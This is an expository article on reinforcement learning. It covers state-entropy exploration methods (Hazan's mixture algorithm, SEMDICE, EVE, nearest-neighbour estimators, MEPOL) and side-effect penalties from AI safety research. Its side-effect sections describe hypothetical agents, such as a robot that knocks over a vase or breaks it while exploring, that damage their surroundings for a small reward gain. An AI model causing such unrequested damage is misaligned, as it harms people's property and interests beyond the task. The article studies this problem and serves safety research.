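# State-entropy exploration and side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning

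## The two aims and the terms they need

State-entropy exploration and side-effect penalties are two methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If a robot is alone in a room with a vase and no task, state-entropy exploration rewards it for bringing about as many different configurations of the room as it can and for dividing its time evenly among them. A side-effect penalty takes away reward when the robot changes the room in ways nobody asked for. Breaking the vase creates a new configuration, which the first method rewards, but it is also a change nobody asked for, which the second penalizes.

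State-entropy exploration prepares an agent for tasks it has not yet been given. Side-effect penalties come from AI safety research, where the concern is that an agent may do its task well but damage something else in the process. Both literatures use the same few terms.

### States, policies and visits

The agent's world is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly by chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available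 action in every state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to maximize its total reward.

Experimenters usually divide the agent's time into episodes, which have a maximum length, and reset the environment between episodes by putting everything back in its starting position. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, trained a simulated robot arm to explore a table with one block on it. Each episode ended after 50 steps or as soon as the block fell off the table. They then started the next episode with the block back at the centre of the table and the gripper above it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assumed no reset between tasks. Their agent starts the second task with the room as it left it, so a broken vase stays broken.

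Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% as much as the same reward now. Krakovna and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then takes 99 further steps on average before it stops.

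The state-visitation distribution is the share of time that an agent following a given policy spends in each state. For episodes of fixed length the recipe is simple: count the steps the agent spends in a state, divide by the length of the episode, and average over many episodes. For a process with no fixed end, Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, give the discounted form

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

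Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Early steps count more than late ones. Without discounting, a state's share is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in it. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum over all states of each state's reward times its share of the visits. So two policies with the same shares earn the same average reward, even if they choose different actions.

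### Entropy of a distribution

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For the state-visitation distribution the formula is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s), with the sum running over all states s.

Suppose the room has only four states. If the agent spends a quarter of its time in each, every state contributes −¼ × log₂ ¼ = ½, and the sum is 2 bits. If the agent spends all its time in one state, the sum is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. If it spends 70 per cent of its time in one state and 10 per cent in each of the other three, the sum is about 1.36 bits. This agent has seen all four states, like the first, but has divided its time less evenly.

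This quantity is the state entropy of a policy. With N states, its maximum is log₂ N bits, reached when the agent visits every state equally often. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit. Coverage is a looser term for how much of the state space an agent visits, and state entropy is one way to measure it.

### Random actions and wide coverage

Readers who know some reinforcement learning will have met entropy in another role. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced, also has an entropy term in its objective, but the term refers to the agent's choice of actions. At every step the agent collects

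r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)),

the task reward plus the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state. The weight α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward, and as α goes to 0 the ordinary objective returns. The agent should succeed "while acting as randomly as possible", in the words of Haarnoja and colleagues. The practical benefit is that the agent does not settle too early on one action when several look about equally good, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

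*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the objective that adds α H(d) to the expected reward, where H(d) is the entropy of the state-visitation distribution. The formulas look alike, but one entropy can be high while the other is 0. Suppose a robot is penned into a corner by furniture, so that none of its four possible moves changes its position. If it picks among the moves with equal probability, its action entropy is 2 bits, the maximum, and its state entropy is 0. A robot that drives a fixed circuit through four squares, spending one step in each, never makes a random choice, so its action entropy is 0, but its long-run state entropy is 2 bits.

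Even in the open, random actions are a slow way to get around because they cancel out. A robot in a long corridor that tosses a fair coin between left and right will typically be about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. In a similar test in 2019, Lee and colleagues placed a simulated agent at the centre of three long hallways, with reward only at the far ends, and recorded where it went during training. The soft actor-critic agent explored one hallway, while the agent with an added state-entropy term in its objective explored all three. This was a small navigation problem, so the result is better evidence of the difference between the two entropies than of the general merit of either algorithm.

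Despite their similar names, "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" conventionally refers to action entropy, and "maximum entropy exploration" refers to state entropy. An agent's objective can include both terms. State entropy matters for the robot and the vase because it depends on which configurations of the room occur.

### Why train without a task reward

Reinforcement learning agents trained on one task reward have learned to play Atari games from the screen image and to master Go, but each can do only what it was trained for. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) cited this limitation as their motivation for *URLB*, a benchmark for agents that begin without a task. Developers of vision and language models address the same problem by first training a model on a large body of unlabelled data, then adapting it to a particular job with few examples. Reward-free pretraining applies this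 method to agents. In the first phase, the agent acts without any task reward and learns from an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience. In the second phase, the experimenters reveal a task reward and measure how quickly the agent adapts. *URLB* allows up to 2 million steps for the first phase and 100,000 for the second. In one of its test environments, a simulated two-legged walker practises without a task, then must learn to stand, walk, run or flip.

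Rare rewards also make learning difficult. Suppose the only reward in the room is for putting a cup on one particular shelf. Every policy that fails to get the cup there scores zero, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, give this as the reason for having a good exploratory policy before the task begins. They add that recorded experience from pretraining helps with a new task only if somebody can go back and mark which steps deserved reward. If the reward appears only when the agent reaches the goal, the agent needs a policy that will take it there.

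The intuition for aiming that policy at high state entropy, which Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, is that an agent whose visits cover the whole state space equally well will find the reward wherever it is. If nobody knows which shelf will matter, the robot should know how to reach them all. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent could efficiently learn to do with no reward signal, and proposed that it visit all states as uniformly as possible. APT (active pre-training) and Proto-RL, two methods from 2021, follow this idea. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, also take uniform long-run coverage as the goal of exploration when no outside reward is available.

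### What a side effect is

The side-effect literature starts with an agent that has a task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer will think of everything. Damage that the reward function leaves out doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so an agent that maximises reward may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on the task.

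Amodei and colleagues expected such accidental changes to be bad on average, because the present state of a room often reflects what people want from it. But they added that a side effect everybody likes need not be avoided, since the real aim is to prevent harm to others and avoiding side effects is a proxy for this. Definitions in the field differ on whether a side effect must be unwanted. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, counts only undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians when it drives fast through a puddle. Krakovna and colleagues write of unnecessary changes to the environment, which people may or may not mind. The broader sense, a change that the task did not require, is more useful for a robot with no task, because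 it does not presuppose a list of what people dislike.

The word "required" matters in that definition because some irreversible effects are part of the task. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against all irreversible actions would forbid making one. A fixed penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state also fails, because breaking the first egg incurs the full penalty and setting the kitchen on fire then adds nothing to it. A usable measure has to distinguish the broken eggs from the fire. Reversibility also comes in degrees. In the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, breaking a vase is irreversible, whereas marks on a wall can be painted over, though the robot may need someone else to do the painting.

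Krakovna and colleagues relate the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action does not change. They say side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same room. For example, a robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. Several proposals use this idea, or a related one, to define an impact penalty, which is subtracted from the reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its environment or what can be achieved there.

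Amodei and colleagues listed "safe exploration" as a separate problem from side effects. They attributed side effects to a reward function that leaves something out, and these would occur even if the agent had learned perfectly. Safe exploration concerns damage the agent does while it is still learning. For example, a cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The two problems are harder to separate in reward-free pretraining, because the reward function then rewards the agent for exploring. A vase that it breaks while exploring is both a side effect and a failure of safe exploration.

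The same 2016 paper contains an early sign of the tension between exploring and leaving things alone. Researchers often reward an agent for empowerment, roughly the amount of influence its actions can have on what happens next, to get interesting behaviour without a task. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment instead, to keep an agent's impact low, and pointed out problems with doing so. State entropy is a different quantity, and it is less obvious from its formula that rewarding it is the opposite of penalising side effects. A robot can raise its state entropy by driving over every square of the floor without moving the vase. This leaves open when, if ever, the two aims are opposites.

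## What maximising state entropy asks an agent to do

An agent that maximises state entropy looks for the policy π whose state-visitation distribution d has the highest entropy:

maximise over π: H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

The formula contains no external reward. The policy affects it only through d, so what the objective means depends on how one counts the agent's time in each state.

### Discounted, finite and long-run time

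Besides the discounted and long-run distributions there is a finite-horizon version for episodes that last from step 0 to step T:

d(s) = 1/(T + 1) × Σ Pr(sₜ = s), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, …, T.

The three can differ a lot. Suppose a robot starts in a room and after one step leaves through a door that locks behind it. The room's share is 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.02 in an episode of 50 steps, and 0 in the long run.

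Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni argue for the long-run version, because a discount factor imposes a timescale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, a state that takes 500 steps to reach can never have a share above 0.7 per cent, however long the agent stays there afterwards. Hazan and colleagues use the discounted version, as do Lee and colleagues in the SEMDICE paper, who also extend their method to the long-run and finite-horizon versions. In the finite-horizon extension, the policy may use a different rule at each time step.

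All three distributions are averages over many runs. Suppose an agent moves between three rooms in a row. It must move at every step, and from the middle room it can go left or right. If it always goes left from there, it never visits the right-hand room. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it spends half its time in the middle and a quarter at each end, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits, the most these rooms allow. Lee and colleagues use a similar three-state example to show that the best policy generally has to act at random.

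Remembering past rooms would not improve this average, because for any policy with memory there is a policy without memory that has the same visitation distribution. The memoryless policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s), where d(s) is the share of time the original agent spends in s, and d(s, a) is the share it spends in s taking action a.

Memory can help an agent get higher entropy within a single run. Suppose the agent starts in the middle room and we count four moments: middle, end, middle, end. The coin-tossing agent visits both ends in half of its runs, for 1.5 bits, and the same end twice in the other half, for 1 bit, so it averages 1.25 bits. An agent that remembers which end it visited last and alternates gets 1.5 bits every time. An agent may therefore need a policy with memory to get high entropy within one run, as Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) discuss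 in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also defines its objective on the visits of an actual run, and points out that the discounted distribution does not record those visits.

### Why no fixed reward expresses the objective

With a fixed reward for each state, a policy's average reward is the sum of d(s) r(s). In the three rooms, if the left end has a higher reward than the right, the best policy always goes left. If both ends have the same reward, tossing a coin gets the same average reward as always going left. No choice of fixed rewards makes the even split better than every alternative, which Hazan and colleagues summarise in their conference slides as "Not a scalar reward function."

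Entropy behaves instead like a reward that changes with the agent's own habits. With natural logarithms, the derivative of H with respect to one state's share is

∂H/∂d(s) = −log d(s) − 1.

The −1 is the same for every state and the shares must add up to 1, so the −1 doesn't affect which states should get more time. The marginal reward for a state is in effect −log d(s). A state that takes up half the agent's time gives a reward of 1 bit, one that takes up a thousandth gives about 10 bits, and one that takes up a millionth gives about 20. The reward falls as the agent visits a state more often, and it grows without bound as the state's share approaches 0.

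Consider an agent that divides its time evenly among four states and has never entered a fifth. Moving 1 per cent of its time to the fifth state raises its entropy by 0.061 bits, or about 6 bits per unit of time moved. Moving only 0.1 per cent raises it by 0.0094 bits, or 9.4 bits per unit. This rate grows without limit as the share of time moved approaches zero, so a penalty of fixed size is weighed against an unbounded rate of reward.

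Missing a state may still reduce the entropy very little. An agent that divides its time evenly among 999 of 1,000 states and never visits the last falls only 0.0014 bits short of the maximum. Hazan and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, minimising the average of log 1/d(s) with all states weighted equally. That average is infinite if any state goes unvisited.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

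The reward −log d(s) depends on where the agent goes, and where the agent goes depends on the reward. An agent that simply maximises the current reward can therefore keep switching between policies forever. Suppose an agent starts at a fork and has always taken the left branch. The right branch now has a far higher reward, so the agent switches to it completely. The left branch then has the higher reward, and the agent switches back.

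Hazan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the old policies and adding each new one with a small weight. They assume two subroutines. One estimates the visitation distribution of a given policy, and the other finds a nearly optimal policy for a given fixed reward, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture of policies.
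2. Set the reward of each state to the gradient of the objective at that estimate, which for entropy is essentially −log d(s).
3. Plan: find a policy that nearly maximises this reward, holding the reward fixed for the round.
4. Mix the new policy in with weight η, and multiply the weights of all the earlier policies by 1 − η.

The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so the mixture's visitation distribution is the weighted average of its members' distributions.

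At the fork, with η = 0.1 and counting only the two branches, the first round gives shares of 0.9 for the left and 0.1 for the right, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The right branch is still worth 3.3 bits against 0.15 for the left, so the next rounds add more of the policy that goes right. After seven rounds, the right branch's share is 52 per cent and the entropy is about 0.999 bits. The shares then fluctuate around one half. A smaller η would keep them closer to one half but would take more rounds to get there.

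This is the conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe. It works because entropy is a concave function of d, so the search can't get stuck on a lesser peak. However, entropy is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which averaging two policies' action probabilities produces a policy with less entropy than the average of the two. A neural network that adjusts action probabilities directly is therefore not guaranteed to avoid getting stuck.

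The proof also requires a bounded gradient, which entropy lacks. Hazan and colleagues replace log d(s) with log(d(s) + σ) for a small positive σ, so the reward for an unvisited state is log(1/σ) instead of infinity. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* uses the same kind of smoothing for the same reason. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.1 in natural-logarithm units, the prescribed σ is 0.00005, which caps the reward for an unvisited state at about 14 bits.

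With this change, the mixture comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible entropy once the number of rounds reaches

(400 N/ε²) × log(10 log N/ε),

where N is the number of states. For 100 states and ε = 0.1 that is about 25 million rounds, each with its own planning problem. The bound is useful as a proof that the work grows moderately with the number of states. It is a poor forecast of how long anyone would have to wait. For objectives that are smooth to begin with, the bound does not depend on the number of states at all.

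### The case for even coverage

The usual argument for maximising state entropy is that a later task may reward any state. Lee and colleagues give a precise version, which they take from Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2022). An opponent chooses the task reward after pretraining. The agent is then penalised for falling short of the best policy and for moving away from its pretrained visitation distribution. The penalty for moving is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the worst case, the total penalty equals the divergence between the visitation distribution of the best policy for the task and the pretrained one.

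If the best policy stays in a single state s, this divergence is −log of the share of time that pretraining spent in s. Dividing the time evenly among the states therefore minimises the worst-case divergence. With four states, an even split gives 2 bits wherever the reward is. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 0.5 bits if the reward is in the most visited state and 3.3 bits if it is in any other.

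This result assumes that an opponent picks the worst reward for the agent, whereas people tend to want a much narrower range of things. The loss is also measured in bits of information, which need not track the number of training steps. And the step to an even distribution assumes that the agent can divide its time freely among states. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single state, and another leads to a room that moves the agent at random between two states. Entropy is highest when the agent spends a third of its time in the first room, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.58 bits. Splitting its time equally between the two rooms lowers that loss to 1 bit, so the entropy maximiser spends too much time in the room with the random movement.

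### A random state against an informative one

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, found a sharper case of the same preference. They say one policy explores at least as well as another if some random procedure can use the first policy's record of actions and observations to imitate the records the second would have produced. The procedure must work in every world the agent might be in.

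Their example has a starting state and two others, which can be called A and B. The agent does not know which of two worlds it is in. In one world the action TEST always leads to A, and in the other it always leads to B. The action RANDOM leads to A or B with equal probability in both worlds. The agent then stays where it is for good. If p is the probability of choosing TEST, the discounted state entropy is

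H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability u. With γ = 0.9 and logarithms to base 2, the values are:

| Probability of TEST | Share of the start | Share of the state TEST leads to | Share of the other state | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 |
| ½ | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 1.20 |
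| 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.37 |

Entropy is highest at p = 0 for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so an entropy maximiser always takes RANDOM. By taking TEST, the agent would learn which world it is in, and it could then imitate RANDOM by tossing a coin. It learns nothing from RANDOM about where TEST would have taken it, and no guessing rule can be right more than half the time in both worlds.

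This missing knowledge can matter for a later task. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and the experimenters return the agent to the start and reward it for reaching A in one attempt. An agent that knows which world it is in takes TEST if TEST leads to A and RANDOM otherwise, so it succeeds 75 per cent of the time on average. An agent that does not know succeeds 50 per cent of the time whichever action it takes.

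The extra 0.9 bits for RANDOM come entirely from averaging over runs. Whichever action the agent takes, it visits the start and one other state in any one run, and the entropy of its discounted visits is 0.47 bits. An objective defined on single runs would give the two actions the same score. That is better than preferring RANDOM, but it still gives no reason to choose TEST.

Viteri and colleagues limit their claim to a single run of the policy that maximises the objective. They don't address what a learning algorithm observes while finding that policy. An algorithm that starts without knowing the transitions would normally have to try TEST to find out that it yields less entropy, and one try reveals which world it is in. With resets, the training data would then contain that information even though the finished policy never takes TEST. The information is missing when someone deploys the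 finished policy in a new copy of the environment, where TEST may lead somewhere else.

They also built the example to show that such a failure is possible, so it doesn't indicate how often the failure happens. Other objectives share this weakness. In another of their examples, agents that maximise empowerment or the surprise of their next observation also skip the informative action, while agents given a discounted reward for information gained about the world take it. Similarly, Adamczyk and colleagues consider their own entropy method ill-suited to "noisy TV" problems, where a source of pure randomness, such as a screen full of static, supplies new observations forever.

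### SEMDICE: learning from stored data

Re-estimating d after every policy change requires the agent to gather a lot of new experience, so most practical methods reuse old experience. APT and Proto-RL estimate −log d(s) from the distances between stored states and their nearest neighbours. But the stored states come from every policy the agent has had so far. Rewarding the agent for reaching states that are rare among them makes the stored data diverse, but the current policy may still visit only a narrow range of states.

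SEMDICE, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, is an off-policy method: it can learn about one policy from data that other policies collected. Its unknowns are the shares d(s, a) themselves, where most methods adjust action probabilities. A set of shares is possible only if the time spent in each state matches the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), where the last sum is over all s′ and a′.

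Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the transition probabilities. Among the shares that satisfy this constraint, SEMDICE maximises the state entropy minus a term that grows as the shares move away from the stored data. Lee and colleagues convert this into a single convex minimisation problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. For each stored state and action, the solution gives the ratio between how often the ideal policy would be in that state and take that action and how often this occurs in the data. Multiplying the data's shares by these ratios and normalising within each state gives the policy.

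The SEMDICE paper tested its method on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 4 actions. Every algorithm collected 10 episodes at a time, up to 1,000. One baseline rewarded visits to states that were rare in the stored data. Its stored data reached nearly maximal entropy, but its policy remained well short of the optimum. Only SEMDICE converged to the best policy. An on-policy method, which uses only fresh data from the current policy, could also get close, but it needed 100 times as many samples. SEMDICE even found the best policy from data that a purely random agent had collected.

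In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Lee and colleagues saved each method's policy after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. They drew 30,000 states from every saved policy and counted them on a 51 × 51 grid of position and speed. SEMDICE's coverage grew steadily and then stabilised. The behaviour of APT, Proto-RL and MEPOL, another entropy method, kept changing throughout training.

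The largest test used the 12 tasks of *URLB*, with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. With the benchmark's usual number of steps and 10 runs per task, SEMDICE adapted better than the other entropy methods and the methods that reward prediction error, but worse than CIC, which learns a repertoire of distinct skills. This is good evidence that a more accurate entropy maximiser makes a better starting point than a less accurate one, but weaker evidence that entropy is the best objective, since CIC did better.

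The neural-network version of SEMDICE also involves approximations that the theory does not. It minimises an upper bound on the intended quantity, and this bound is exact only if the environment has no randomness. It estimates how densely the stored data cover the states from nearest-neighbour distances. Lee and colleagues leave a formal analysis of its convergence to future work.

### EVE: eigenvectors instead of rollouts

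Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni's algorithm EVE, from March 2026, computes the policy directly from a table of the environment's transitions, without rollouts (trial runs of the current policy). It maximises the long-run entropy of d(s, a), the distribution over state-action pairs. This is not quite the same as maximising state entropy. The robot penned into a corner, for example, has a state entropy of 0 but a state-action entropy of 2 bits.

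EVE starts from a known result about a slightly different problem, in which the agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy. For any fixed reward, one can build a matrix from the transitions, the reference policy and the reward. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. This matrix has two dominant eigenvectors, u for multiplication from the left and v for multiplication from the right. The vector u determines the best policy, and the product u(s, a) v(s, a) is the share of time that policy spends on each state-action pair.

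The entropy objective requires a reward of −log d(s, a), so Adamczyk and colleagues set the reward to −log u(s, a) v(s, a) and solved for vectors that are consistent with the reward they define. In the simplest case this leads to a repeated update:

u(s, a) ← √( Σ P(s′, a′ | s, a) u(s′, a′) / Σ P(s, a | s̄, ā) / u(s̄, ā) ).

In the main fraction, the numerator sums over the pairs that can follow (s, a), and the denominator sums the terms P(s, a | s̄, ā)/u(s̄, ā) over the pairs that can precede it. Each update thus balances the ways out of a situation against the ways in. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to a solution that is unique up to scale. The penalty for deviating from the reference policy still distorts that solution, so EVE makes the new policy the next reference and starts again. The entropy never falls from one round to the next, and the penalty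 vanishes once the policy stops changing.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE in CliffWorld, a small grid with four moves, where stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. Over five initialisations, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations than the mixture algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and than several methods that recompute −log d(s, a) from rollouts. Its entropy came close to log(N × 4), the value for perfectly even coverage of N states and four actions. The rollout methods went back and forth, much like the agent at the fork, until Adamczyk and colleagues slowed the changes in the reward.

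One small grid is a narrow test of EVE, which also relies on strong assumptions. It requires the full transition table, a deterministic environment, and a route from every state to every other. A room with a breakable vase fails the last condition unless somebody resets it, as CliffWorld does after a fall. A table is also unworkable when the state is a camera image, because the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice.

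## Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

When every camera image is new, counting visits gives each of the N observed states a probability of 1/N. The estimated entropy is then log N, whether the robot has moved around the room or only shaken slightly in a corner. The states are farther apart in the first case, and nearest-neighbour estimators, also called particle estimators, use the distances between states to estimate entropy. Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed the basic method in 1987, and APT and Proto-RL use a version that Singh and colleagues published in 2003.

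### From distances to entropy

For continuous states, a probability density f(x) replaces the shares d(s). It gives the probability per unit of length, area or volume around x, and the entropy is

H(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx.

State entropy is the average of −ln f(x) over the states the agent visits, so estimating it mainly requires estimating the density f at each sampled state.

Suppose there are N sampled states, each a list of q numbers. Around a sample xᵢ, draw the smallest ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, with radius Rᵢ and volume Vᵢ. The ball takes in k of the other samples, so it should hold about k/N of the probability. Dividing by the volume gives

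f(xᵢ) ≈ k/(N Vᵢ).

Where samples are close together, the balls are small and the estimated density is high. This estimate assumes that the density is constant inside each ball, as *Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023) states explicitly. The assumption matters more as the balls get larger.

Taking minus the logarithm, averaging over the samples and adding a correction gives the estimator:

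Ĥ = −(1/N) Σ ln( k/(N Vᵢ) ) + ln k − ψ(k).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The correction is needed because the probability inside the ball varies from sample to sample. Its average is k/N, but its logarithm averages less than ln(k/N). Without the correction, the estimate would be too low by about 0.58 for k = 1, 0.18 for k = 3 and 0.04 for k = 12. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same method, warns of high bias in the uncorrected version when k or N is small.

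The volume of a ball in q dimensions is

Vᵢ = π^(q/2) Rᵢ^q / Γ(q/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Putting this into the estimator and separating the terms gives

Ĥ = (q/N) Σ ln Rᵢ + ln N − ψ(k) + (q/2) ln π − ln Γ(q/2 + 1).

Everything after the first term depends only on N, k and q. If these stay fixed, the policy with the largest sum of log distances also has the largest estimated entropy. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021; APT) and *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021; Proto-RL) therefore drop the constants and describe the entropy as proportional to the sum. Strictly, the estimate is a positive multiple of the sum plus a constant, but the sum is enough for comparing policies.

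The sum has one log distance for each sample, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use a sample's log distance as the reward for that state. This reward replaces −log d(s), which requires knowing the density.

### Five points on a line

For example, suppose four states lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10. With k = 1, their nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 1 and 8. The full estimator gives 3.18 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 24. The points span only 10, so four samples are far too few for an accurate estimate, but the distances still show that the state at 10 is unusual.

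In practice, the reward is usually some form of ln(1 + distance). This formula gives 0.69 for each of the first three points and 2.20 for the point at 10. If the agent then visits a state at 9.5, the distance at 10 falls to 0.5 and the reward there falls to 0.41, even though the state itself has not changed. Every visit lowers the reward nearby, which encourages the agent to move elsewhere.

The added 1 prevents a reward of minus infinity when two states coincide, but it also makes the differences between rewards depend on the scale of the coordinates. If all the coordinates shrink by a factor of 100, the plain logarithms of the distances all fall by 4.6, so the value for the point at 10 is still 2.08 higher than the others. With the added 1, the reward becomes 0.08 for that point and 0.01 for the others, so the difference almost disappears unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

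The method depends on the choice of neighbours. When Liu and Abbeel changed APT to measure distances to randomly chosen states instead of the nearest ones, its median score on 26 Atari games fell from 47.5 to 20.8, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play. Distance to a random state measures how far a state is from the bulk of the data, but it can't be used to tell whether the agent has been there before.

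### What the encoder does to the vase

The entropy of a density depends on the coordinates, unlike the entropy of a discrete distribution, which stays the same however the states are labelled. Measuring a corridor in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. This does not affect comparisons between policies, because it adds the same amount to each one's entropy, but uneven stretching does. Suppose the coordinates map the left half of the corridor onto a length of 9 and the right half onto a length of 1. Even coverage in these coordinates means spending 90 per cent of the time in the left half.

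Raw pixels are poor coordinates for measuring distances between states. A colour image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking a vase that covers 10 × 10 pixels, and so changing each of their numbers by 0.5, moves the image by 8.7. Dimming the lights so that every number in the image changes by 0.06 moves it just as far. Yarats and colleagues add that no algorithm could explore every possible image. Agents that learn from images therefore use an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short vector, and measure distances between the vectors.

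The reward for breaking a vase then depends on the encoder. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, the robot's position along a track in metres and a vase coordinate, which is 0 for a whole vase and w for a broken one. The robot has visited every metre mark from 0 to 10 with the vase whole. With k = 1, driving on to 11 earns ln 2 = 0.69, and breaking the vase while standing at 5 earns ln(1 + w). If w is 0.01, breaking the vase earns 0.01, about a seventieth of the reward for driving on. If w is 20, it earns 3.04, more than four times the reward for driving on.

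The value of w is a by-product of the encoder's training, which had nothing to do with vases. APT's encoder, for example, learns to place randomly shifted and recoloured copies of an image close together, so it may give little weight to a stain that only changes the colour of a carpet. Another common method trains the encoder to help a second network infer the action taken between two successive observations. The robot's own movement will often be enough to identify the action, in which case the training does little to make the encoder record the vase.

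The time between the two observations also matters. Sun, Qian and Miao (2023) argue in *CUDC* that earlier methods limit the variety of the features by always training on observations three steps apart. Their method lengthens the gap by a step whenever the agent can match most states in a batch with their later states. The data it collected led to better performance on later tasks than data from other unsupervised methods. *CUDC* also changes the exploration reward and gives some data more weight, so the gain cannot be attributed to the longer gap alone.

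Information can also disappear before it reaches the encoder. If the vase is behind a sofa, the image may be the same whether the vase is whole or broken. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) studies agents that maximise the entropy of their observations because they cannot see the true state. It proves upper and lower bounds on how well observation entropy approximates the entropy of the true states. The bounds depend only on properties of the function that turns states into observations, so a good approximation requires suitable sensors, however well the agent explores.

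### MEPOL: reweighting old samples

*Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) introduced MEPOL, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the whole entropy estimate, rather than turning the estimate into a separate reward for each state. But after the first adjustment, the samples no longer come from the current policy.

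MEPOL corrects for this by importance weighting: a state that the new policy would reach twice as often counts double. To find the weight of a state, MEPOL takes each action on the way there, divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and multiplies the ratios. It then scales the weights to add up to 1. If Wᵢ is the total weight of the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ, the density estimate becomes Wᵢ/Vᵢ and the estimator becomes

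Ĥ = −Σ (Wᵢ/k) ln(Wᵢ/Vᵢ) + ln k − ψ(k).

If the policy has not changed, every weight is 1/N, Wᵢ is k/N, and the original formula returns.

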